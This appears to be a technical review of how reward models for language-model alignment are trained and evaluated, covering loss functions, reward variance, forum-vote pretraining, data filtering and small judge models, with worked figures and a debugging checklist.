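A network can also score below chance after learning to minimize its loss exactly as intended. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small version of one of Google's language models, using answers to a single question: "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. A simulated annotator preferred a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, so it chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases.

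In one training set, each of the 800 queries had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. In the other, each had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. Both runs took 150 updates. Averaged over three seeds, the reward model trained on two answers per query was right on about 70% of test pairs, while the one trained on four was right on less than 50%.

The loss for a choice among several answers extends the pairwise loss. It takes the probability of choosing answer i to be

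e^rᵢ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + … + e^rₖ).

This formula assumes that the odds between two answers stay the same whatever else is on the list, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu and colleagues give an example where this fails. If half of all people prefer dogs, half should still choose "dog" when "feline" is added to a choice between "dog" and "cat". But the formula gives all three words equal scores, so it predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time.

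The same thing happens with the four answers. Let a be the score of a concise answer and b the score of an informative one. The concise answer wins 30% of the time, so the best fit satisfies

e^a / (e^a + 3e^b) = 0.3,

which gives a − b = ln(9/7) ≈ 0.25. The network scores the concise answer higher, although 70% of the choices went against it. With one answer of each kind, the fit is a − b = ln(3/7) ≈ −0.85, the correct order. The reversal happens whenever the majority's share is smaller than its share of the list, here 70% against 75%. With 80% of choices going to GPT-4, the same method would have learned the right order.

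The problem would be hard to spot from the training curve. If the annotator has no preference among the three informative answers, the lowest possible loss is 1.380, while a network that gives all four answers the same score has a loss of ln 4, or 1.386. With such a small difference, an experimenter could easily conclude that the network is too small to learn.

Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice into several pairs might be more robust, though possibly with flaws of its own. It doesn't help to count the chosen answer as the winner against each of the other three, which is the most obvious method. In 100 queries, the 70 wins for GPT-4 produce 70 pairs in which an informative answer beats the concise one, but the 30 wins for GPT-3.5 produce 90 pairs in which the concise answer beats an informative one. The concise answer wins 56% of these pairs, and the fitted scores are the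 same as before. Full rankings avoid the problem because an annotator who wants detail places all three informative answers above the concise one, so the pairs split 210 to 90 in favour of GPT-4. InstructGPT's labellers ranked all the answers, so its grouped loss did not have this problem.

### The choice of pretrained network

OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, tried reward models based on several Pythia networks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama with half of its layers frozen, and a small BLOOMZ model. According to the team's draft report on Weights & Biases, a site for tracking experiments, the choice of pretrained network affected final accuracy more than the learning rate, dropout or weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero).

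The draft describes ten runs but doesn't list their accuracies in its text. The networks differed in size as well as pretraining, so "choice of network" partly means choice of size. The result also depends on how widely the team varied the settings. Differences among reasonable learning rates may be small, as they were for InstructGPT. The result is consistent with the OPT failure, where a setting may have been far from reasonable.

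The final reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT started from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on question-answering datasets, but starting from plain GPT-3 or from the version trained on demonstrations gave similar results. Extra training on the same pretrained network made little difference there, while the choice of pretrained network mattered in OpenAssistant's runs. OpenAssistant also scored its chatbots with reward models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the two ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

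### Scores too close together for training a policy

Whatever caused the tiny margins in the first OPT run, they would make that model a very slow teacher. The first section described the finding of Razin and colleagues that a policy learns slowly when its likely answers all get nearly the same score. The core of the argument is short. Suppose the policy chooses from a fixed list of answers, and one adjustable number θᵢ per answer determines the probabilities pᵢ through the same exponential formula as above. If r̄ is the average score, its slope with respect to θᵢ is

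pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The squared length of the gradient is the sum of pᵢ²(rᵢ − r̄)². Probabilities are at most 1, so this sum is at most the reward variance, which is the sum of pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)². The gradient's length is therefore at most the standard deviation of the rewards. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 0 and 1, each component of the gradient has size 0.25. With rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, each has size 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, though the ranking is the same.

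Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly early on, because the higher derivatives are small too. Training is therefore slow. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises their lower bound on the training time tenfold, and the bound doesn't include accuracy. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but their experiments used ordinary sampled gradients and showed the same pattern.

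The KL penalty makes the problem worse. The policy that maximises r − β·KL multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). With β at 0.05, a score difference of 0.0005 changes the odds between two answers by only 1%, however long training lasts. Multiplying all the scores by a constant c would raise their variance by a factor of c², and lowering β would have a similar effect on the final policy. Razin and colleagues caution that artificially inflating the variance in this way can cause problems. It enlarges errors as much as real differences, and it can't restore differences already lost to rounding.

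Changing the training data is a more promising way to raise the variance. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself. The rest had answers from a public dataset, and a gold reward model labelled everything. Three of the five show the pattern:

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
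|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The model in the top row looks by far the worst on the usual kind of test, which measures accuracy on the dataset's answers. After one epoch of policy training, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with this accuracy. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. The exact values mean little because they come from a handful of reward models, one of which the team deliberately built to have low variance.

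### Scores that spread too far

Too much spread can also do harm. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that trained successfully but did worse on unfamiliar answers. The score is the product of the norm (length) of the score head's weight vector, the norm of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between them. Over four seeds each, the norm of the score head stayed close to its starting value of 1, so wider margins had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers grew throughout training, much more for some pairs than for others. Hong and colleagues attribute overconfidence and poor generalisation to the resulting spread in hidden-state norms.

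Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the pairwise loss:

λ × (average of all scores in the batch)².

The pairwise loss depends only on margins, so it doesn't stop the general level of the scores from drifting apart between prompts. Differentiating the penalty's formula shows that it pushes equally on every answer in the batch, in proportion to the batch's average score. The paper instead describes it as pushing on each answer in proportion to that answer's own score. The equal push doesn't change the margins in any one update, but over many random batches it discourages differences between prompts, because a batch with several high-scoring prompts has an average far from zero.

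The penalty's benefits are mixed. On RM-Bench, a test with easy, normal and hard pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.8% on the hard pairs without the penalty and 55.7% with the strongest one. Its score on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and its overall score stayed at about 70%. The version without the penalty was another team's published model, so it may also have differed in other training details. A policy trained with a moderate penalty wrote answers about 40% shorter, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 8.4% to 9.0%.

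This doesn't contradict the argument for high reward variance. A policy learns from the differences in score between its answers to the same prompt, and the penalty mainly restrains differences between prompts. But the penalty won't fix a run with chance-level accuracy if all the scores are close to zero, because the penalty is then close to zero too.

### A checklist for a run at chance

The easy checks come first below, so that an experimenter considers model size only after ruling out faults that would stop a network of any size from training.

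1. Score one text several times, alone and in batches with longer texts. The results should agree to within rounding. Then print the token from which the code takes the score, and confirm that it comes after the point where the two answers diverge.
2. Look at twenty pairs exactly as the network receives them, after cutting and padding. Check that the labels are the right way round, count the pairs that have become identical, and make sure the network has one output. If people chose from more than two answers, work out which order the loss would favour with a perfect fit.
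3. Print the loss to at least six decimal places, with the mean and standard deviation of the margins and the number of ties. Margins of exactly zero point to the input or the score position. Tiny margins suggest collapsed hidden states, and wide margins unrelated to the labels suggest that the network has barely moved from its random start.
4. Turn off dropout and train on fifty pairs until the network has memorised them. If it can't, compare the weights before and after an update, because 16-bit rounding may be discarding the changes. Keep a 32-bit copy of the weights and try again.
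5. Try learning rates from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, each roughly three times the last, with the number of pairs per update fixed. A few hundred updates should be enough to show which rates lower the held-out loss. Then repeat the best rate with a batch four or eight times as large.
6. Run the best setting with at least three seeds, and test on several thousand pairs. If some seeds learn and others don't, the network is large enough and the training is unstable.
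7. Replace the network with a different pretrained one of about the same size. If the new one learns, the cause was pretraining or some detail of the old network's design.
8. Train a larger network from the same family on the same pairs, with its own search for a learning rate. If it learns and the small one still fails at every rate and seed, size becomes the likeliest explanation. If both fail, suspect the labels.

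## Models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on forum votes

Anthropic trained on forum votes before training on human comparisons. At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues trained on votes alone, using about 15 million pairs of replies from Stack Exchange. They used the same settings for three model sizes. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got steadily better at spotting planted flaws but did not improve on questions with a right answer. None of the models, including the one with 72 billion parameters, got better at predicting subjective choices as the data grew.

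### The forum data

To choose a source, Wang and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site gave 83.3%. RewardBench also covers chat and safety, so much of what a model learns from votes seems to carry over between topics.

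Each pair consists of two replies that answer the same question but have different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). If the asker accepted a reply, that counts as one more upvote. A model learned about as much from pairs whose replies were only one or two votes apart as from pairs more than ten votes apart.

The team also tried to clean the data by discarding pairs where the vote contradicted an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model. This helped a lot on Quora but hardly at all on Stack Exchange. A model trained only on discarded pairs scored between 16% and 20% on RewardBench, nearly the reverse of a normal result. Wang and colleagues conclude that these votes express real preferences and are not noise, but the experiment can't distinguish the two. A model trained on pairs selected because they contradict a reward model will learn to reverse that model's rankings, whether the voters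 had different tastes or made mistakes.

The main runs started from three Qwen2.5 language models. Each model made one pass through the pairs, in 1,536 updates of about 10,000 pairs. The learning rate rose to 3 × 10⁻⁶ over the first tenth of training and then stayed there.

### Three kinds of test

Wang and colleagues tracked the pairwise loss on public test sets as training went on, and the results depended on what kind of judgement a test required:

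| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws: factual errors, off-topic or incomplete answers | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Checkable answers: code, mathematics, exam questions, following instructions | Improved on none of six | Improved slightly on two, got worse on others | Improved on all six |
| Subjective choices by site visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

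The 1.5-billion-parameter model clearly learned something. It made progress on planted flaws, and its loss on RewardBench's safety questions kept falling after the larger models' losses had levelled off. On another safety test, its loss fell while the 72-billion-parameter model's rose, apparently because more training made the largest model more cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous.

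Loss is an imperfect measure here because overconfidence can raise it without changing any ranking. Overconfidence could explain part of the 7-billion-parameter model's decline and could hide a small gain in accuracy at 1.5 billion.

Knowledge from pretraining is a likely reason for the difference between sizes. Votes can teach a model to prefer correct replies, but it can only apply that preference to a graduate-level science question if it can tell which answer is correct, which is much harder than recognising an off-topic answer.

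### Length as a first guess

Wang and colleagues suggest instead that judges with little training or capacity are weak because they rely on features that are easy to see. They split held-out forum pairs by whether voters preferred the longer or the shorter reply. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% where the longer reply had won, but only 57% where the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about level, while the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

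A simple model shows how strong the early bias was. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The two accuracies then fit an average lead of 0.55 for the better reply and a bonus of 0.37 for the longer one:

- longer reply preferred: 0.55 + 0.37 = 0.92, or 82% correct
- shorter reply preferred: 0.55 − 0.37 = 0.18, or 57% correct

Without the bonus, accuracy would be 71% in both groups.

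The models' choices also correlated more strongly with length than the voters' choices did, though the correlation tended to fall with more data and larger models. Wang and colleagues call this over-reliance, but a well-trained judge with limited knowledge would show the same pattern. If people prefer the longer reply 60% of the time, their choices have a correlation of 0.2 with length. A judge whose only input is length agrees with people most often by always choosing the longer reply, so its choices have a correlation of 1 with length. Length is also a partly legitimate cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which balancing the training data for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

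A judge that relies on length does badly on a test where the correct answers tend to be shorter. In one set of coding problems, the correlation between being correct and being longer was −0.62 for answers written by Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A judge that always chose the longer answer would get about 19% of those pairs right. Wang and colleagues removed those pairs from the test. On pairs from the other three models that wrote answers, the same judge would score between 43% and 52%.

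However, length can't be the main reason the smallest model failed on checkable answers. The team repeated the analysis with a style correction, which fits the best combination of a model's score margin and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. The correction changed the losses on some tests but not the main trends. If the small model had merely relied too much on length, the correction should have improved its results.

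### Could the shared settings explain the result at 1.5 billion?

Wang and colleagues tested their training settings only on the 7-billion-parameter model. Learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ gave similar results, with the middle one slightly better. Results kept improving as the batch size grew from 2,500 to 40,000 pairs, but every run had 256 updates, so the largest batch also used 16 times as much data as the smallest.

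The smallest model may have needed a higher learning rate. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues chose a rate three times as high at 1.3 billion parameters as at 6.7 billion. Measured by average learning rate times number of updates, as in the section on summaries, the 1.5-billion-parameter forum model appears to have received roughly 60% as much training as OpenAI's tuned model of similar size, and the 7-billion-parameter model about 175% as much as its counterpart.

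Later work suggests that the best learning rate varies less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also used a single rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in its final runs, and reported that switching to this rate and to batches of 10,240 had "negligible impact on performance". In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried five rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ and found 10⁻⁶ best for all their starting models, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters.

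The pattern of results is stronger evidence, because a learning rate that was too low should have slowed progress on every kind of test. Instead, during the same 1,536 updates, the smallest model improved on planted flaws but not on checkable answers. The shared settings may have made it somewhat worse overall, but they are unlikely to explain why it improved on one kind of test and not the other. Retraining it on a million pairs at 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ would test this and take little compute.

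### A sudden drop in the largest model's loss

After about 12.6 million pairs, or about 1,260 updates, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped as the gradient briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences.

The training curve alone isn't enough to confirm this. In the 1-billion-parameter reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues, the loss fell and the gradient rose in the same way whenever training began another pass through old pairs. Wang and colleagues used each pair only once, but the loss would also drop if later pairs reused earlier replies, or if the data shifted towards easier questions.

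If the drop reflected a real discovery, performance on other tests should improve with it, but the published results show little sign of this. When the team used the forum models to choose among 256 answers, performance peaked after 0.6 million pairs on one chatbot test and after about 10 million on another, both before the drop. The team also fine-tuned copies of the 72-billion-parameter model saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. The 5-million copy already showed substantial gains, and results on checkable answers rose steadily from there. Repeating the run with the data in a different order would show whether the model or the data caused the drop.

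### Fine-tuning after the forum stage

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the two larger models on three other preference datasets, starting from either the forum-trained model or the plain language model. The table shows how many percentage points the forum stage added, after the correction for style. The figures are simple averages over eight tests with checkable answers and three with planted flaws, plus a single test based on visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots.

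| Test and model size | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers, 7 billion | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Checkable answers, 72 billion | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Planted flaws, 7 billion | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Planted flaws, 72 billion | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Visitors' choices, 7 billion | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Visitors' choices, 72 billion | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

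The forum stage helped most when other data were scarce. On checkable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9% with the forum stage and 7,000 pairs. Without the forum stage, it averaged 72.2% with 100,000 pairs and 78.1% with 800,000. The three datasets also differ in quality, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of quantity alone.

Much of the benefit came from the model relying less on style. With 7,000 fine-tuning pairs and no style correction, the forum stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on planted flaws from 59.4% to 74.1%, a gain of 14.7 points, compared with 4.8 points after the correction.

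The forum stage also made the reward model better for training a policy. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with two 72-billion-parameter reward models, one that had gone through the forum stage and one that had not. On the company's own tests, the forum-trained reward model raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 for code and from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing, but only from 70.3 to 71.4 for open questions. The published comparisons leave out the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is close to the size where Anthropic's forum stage stopped helping smaller models.

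### Why subjective choices are different

A test with checkable answers has one standard of correctness, and a better judge comes closer to it. Subjective labels come from people or models with different standards, and training on forum votes can move a judge away from those standards. Wang and colleagues found that their models came to prefer shorter answers as training went on. In the chatbot test where performance peaked after 0.6 million pairs, an AI judge is asked for the best output "from a human perspective". The instructions for the test where performance kept improving until 10 million pairs explicitly call for concise answers.

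Such conflicts don't explain all the subjective results. For HelpSteer2, a dataset whose trained annotators followed written guidelines, the style correction made almost no difference, and more forum data still didn't help. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question.

Some labels that count as subjective are wrong. In one Chatbot Arena example, the question was whether a + c must divide b + d when a divides b and c divides d. The visitor preferred an answer that claimed to prove this, but there are counterexamples: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The forum-trained model scored the false proof −1.84 and the correct answer 0.76, which counted as an error because it disagreed with the visitor's preference.

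Increasing model size improves accuracy less on subjective choices than on checkable answers. With 800,000 fine-tuning pairs and no training on forum votes, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy on visitors' choices from 66.2% to 68.1%, and average accuracy on checkable answers from 72.4% to 78.1%.

Creative writing is a harder case. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for it with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the team removed those with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the instructions. Trained annotators graded the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

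Four public reward models with score heads, of 7 to 27 billion parameters, averaged 52.7%. Ying and colleagues describe this as indistinguishable from chance and report that a larger model did no better. But one of the four scored 62.6% in English, nearly nine standard errors above 50%. Size doesn't explain its better score, because it had 7 billion parameters, the low end of the range.

The evidence about larger models is weaker than it appears. The English results of the 27-billion-parameter model match those of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in seven of eight genres, in the average and in the standard deviation, which suggests a copying error. That leaves the Chinese pairs, on which the 27-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored 52.0%. With 600 pairs, each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The two models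 also started from different language models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

The large differences between genres are also weak evidence. One model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but it probably judged two out of eleven pairs correctly, since nearly all the results for that genre are multiples of one eleventh.

Three judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing did better on average. Two of them came from the same series, and size helped there, with the 14-billion-parameter judge beating the 7-billion-parameter one by 62.5% to 56.8% in English and by 62.6% to 50.3% in Chinese. Differences in training mattered more than size. The best judge had only 7 billion parameters and scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, while a general language model with 235 billion parameters and no special training as a judge scored 46.4% and 50.5%.

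### Patterns that belong to the dataset

Subjective datasets also contain patterns that have little to do with the quality of an answer. To find out which of these a reward model memorises, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on each of two datasets, leaving out each user's pairs from five of the copies. For every pair, they then calculated

memorisation = (average probability of the right choice if trained on the pair) − (the same average if not).

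If model copies trained on a pair give the preferred answer a probability of 0.9, and copies not trained on that pair give it 0.4, the memorisation score is 0.5.

Verhoeven's models struggled with unseen pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter or simpler, and had to memorise such pairs during training. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind improved. This may be because Wang's models saw millions of new forum pairs, while Verhoeven's saw fewer than 140,000 pairs three times each. The extra passes lowered the held-out accuracy of Verhoeven's models by two or three points.

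The strongest cue in the first dataset was which model wrote an answer. The second dataset lacked this cue because a single language model wrote all the answers, and the reward models instead memorised a pattern among the annotators. Memorisation was especially high for people with at most a secondary education, who made up 14% of the users. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models were never given this information, so they must have inferred it from the prompts and choices. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or topics that could explain this.

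The models also used much of their memory for easy pairs, where the user strongly preferred one answer. Widening the margin on such pairs is a safe way to lower the training loss, but it teaches the model little about close decisions. The loss function for the first dataset took the strength of each preference into account, which may have encouraged this, but the same pattern appeared in the second dataset, where the loss function did not include preference strength.

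A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model on the first dataset led to the same conclusions. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. The team trained only about 2% of the 1-billion-parameter model's weights, which usually reduces memorisation, so full training might produce stronger effects. Their analysis finds associations, so it can't prove which cue caused a particular choice.

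### Reward models trained without labels

Fan and colleagues made preference pairs from mathematical web pages, without annotators. They cut the text into stretches of 1,536 tokens and split each into an opening of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. For each opening, the true continuation counts as the preferred answer, and the continuations of the other openings in the batch count as rejected ones. A batch of 32 gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. The full training budget of 11 million tokens allows about 220 updates at that batch size.

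The results depended heavily on where Fan and colleagues split the text. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, allowing cuts in the middle of a sentence raised the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by up to 7.7 points, while cutting only between sentences raised it by 0.8. They think that cutting only between sentences put passages that were less related to each other in the same batch, so the wrong continuations were too easy to reject.

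They applied the method to four starting models:

| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.8 | 57.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, the Qwen model beat the Llama model by 10 points on RewardBench 2, while tripling the size of the Llama model added only 3 points. The starting model therefore mattered more than size in this range. Unlike the Llama models, the Qwen models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the gap may reflect that training instead of the model family.

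Part of each model's score was present before any reward training. Five untrained score heads on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, with a 95% interval from 22% to 30%, and the Qwen models started higher. Fan and colleagues also used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a reward for training a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with the trained reward model and to 39.9% with an untrained score head, so training the reward model on web text contributed about 2 of the 15 points gained. The 42.0% and 39.9% figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the run's best result over five epochs.

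The small Llama models may have scored low for reasons other than their size. A 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model from Skywork, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scores 64.4 on RewardBench 2. The public 7-billion-parameter reward models that Fan and colleagues list score between 16.1 and 68.8 on the same test.

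## Recent judges of 150 million to 8 billion parameters

Skywork's developers attribute their small reward models' strong scores to the quality of the training data. Other teams have tried to improve small models by giving them both answers together, or by training them to write out their reasoning before choosing. One of the resulting judges has only 150 million parameters.

### Two encoders that fill in a blank

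In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) turned two encoders, ModernBERT-base (150 million parameters) and ModernBERT-large (400 million), into preference judges. An encoder reads the whole text at once, rather than from left to right like most language models, and is pretrained to guess hidden words.

Pan tried three formats. The conventional one condenses the hidden states into a single list of numbers and feeds it to a new classification head. The second labels every token of the preferred answer as good and every token of the rejected answer as bad, which gives the network more to learn from in each pair. Neither of these worked well. In the third format, the network reads an instruction, both answers and the words "The better option is choice", then fills in a hidden word, 0 or 1. Pan reports that this worked much better but gives no scores for the other two. One likely reason is that filling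 in a word uses the output layer the encoder already has, whereas a classification head starts from random weights.

Pan also limited how much of each network training could change. Layer freezing keeps the lower layers as pretraining left them and trains only the upper ones. Low-rank adaptation leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, a correction of rank 128 has 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 1,048,576. Pan used a variant called DoRA, which sets the new weights to

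W′ = m · (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖.

The division scales each column to length 1, and m sets its new length, so training can adjust a column's direction and length separately.

The experiments produced specialist reward models for chat, reasoning and safety, and one model trained on all three kinds of data. The table compares their accuracy on RewardBench with that of two other reward models.

| Judge | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
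|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 150 million | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Specialists, 400 million | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| One network for everything, 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, 400 million | 82.8% | 38.5% | 73.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3 reward model, 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The specialists' averages overstate their performance, because each combines three networks and uses the test's categories to choose between them. Still, the single network did worse than even the 150-million-parameter specialists, and averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good generalist either. About two-thirds of the combined training pairs were chat, so the single network may have learned too little from the other pairs. But it was also nearly 8 points worse at chat, although its training data included all the chat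 pairs. Bai and colleagues had also found that small networks struggle to learn helpfulness and harmlessness together.

OpenAssistant's DeBERTa is an encoder of the same size, but it ranked only 38.5% of reasoning pairs correctly, so it had learned a cue that favors the worse answer in those pairs. So training data and format can together change reasoning accuracy by more than 50 points at 400 million parameters.

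Pan acknowledges that the comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model isn't like for like. In the standard test, a reward model scores each answer alone, while Pan's judges are given both answers at once. These judges also can't score a single answer, so choosing the best of n answers takes at least n − 1 comparisons.

An automated search chose each judge's learning rate, number of frozen layers, correction rank and instruction wording. The winning settings varied widely. The 400-million-parameter chat specialist had 26 of its 28 layers frozen, and the safety specialist only 7. Pan mentions no separate validation set, and if the search picked winners by their RewardBench scores, those scores are too optimistic. Pan suggests that DoRA draws out reasoning ability the encoders already had, but leaves testing each method separately to future work. The chosen learning rates ranged from 1.5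 to 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 5 to 30 times the 3 × 10⁻⁶ that several teams used for much larger networks. This fits the suspicion that using the same rate for all model sizes has undertrained small reward models.

### Forty million pairs, and how Skywork filtered them

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used the usual score head and pairwise loss and focused on the data. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all containing text by language models, and kept 26 million.

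In the first stage, human annotators checked pairs using search engines and chatbots, with written guidance for each pair. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Language models then labelled more pairs, using up to eight similar human-labelled examples for each. The team trained a reward model on these labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those the model got wrong. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

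The second stage was automatic. The team trained another reward model only on pairs that people had checked. A pair stayed in the dataset if its label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language models.

All the reward models below trained on the same 26 million pairs with the same settings. The last column shows INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

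| Test | Qwen 0.6B | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 3B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B | Llama 8B | Earlier 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| PPE Preference (visitors' choices) | 65.3 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 64.2 |
| PPE Correctness (checkable answers) | 68.3 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 64.4 |
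| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 74.5 | 76.7 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors) | 74.4 | 76.3 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 75.4 |
| JudgeBench (hard, checkable answers) | 67.6 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| Average | 70.9 | 72.3 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter one on five of the seven tests, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model beat it on three. The smallest model also ranked 68% of the checkable answers correctly, so the 1.5-billion-parameter forum model's failure to improve on such answers doesn't show that a model of that size is too small to judge them.

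The starting network also mattered. At 8 billion parameters, Llama averaged 6.5 points more than Qwen on the same data, while doubling Qwen from 4 to 8 billion added only 1.5. Miao, Liang and Du (2026) found something similar in *AdaJudge* with a much smaller dataset of 40,500 pairs. With a standard score head, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 62.3% and 63.1% on JudgeBench, while Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored only 55.1%.

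The Skywork team used an earlier collection of 16 million pairs to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. The table shows average scores at the start and after eight rounds of adding data.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
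| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The filtered sets were smaller than the unfiltered one, so the gain from filtering came from the quality of the pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't raise the score above the seed model's, but with human-guided filtering, more data kept helping. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the collection, beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The team doesn't report this experiment for its smallest networks, which may need more pairs to reach a given score.

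Human checking helped much more when annotators had good tools. In a separate one-round test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With notes on what to look for, the score rose to 72.1, and with search engines and chatbots it rose to 74.2.

Much of the small models' ability therefore comes from larger ones. The language models that labelled the data averaged 86.0 on the seven tests when they voted together, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Skywork ran these large judges only during labelling, so anyone who uses the reward model doesn't need to run them.

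### What a high RewardBench score can hide

Once a judge scores 85% or 90% on RewardBench, its score is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. The Skywork team compared 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring above 90% on RewardBench didn't reliably do better on newer tests than those scoring about 80%. RewardBench's creators have acknowledged that its reasoning pairs may contain incidental cues. Pan's specialists matched the 70-billion-parameter model in this same reasoning category, and Pan didn't try them on a harder test.

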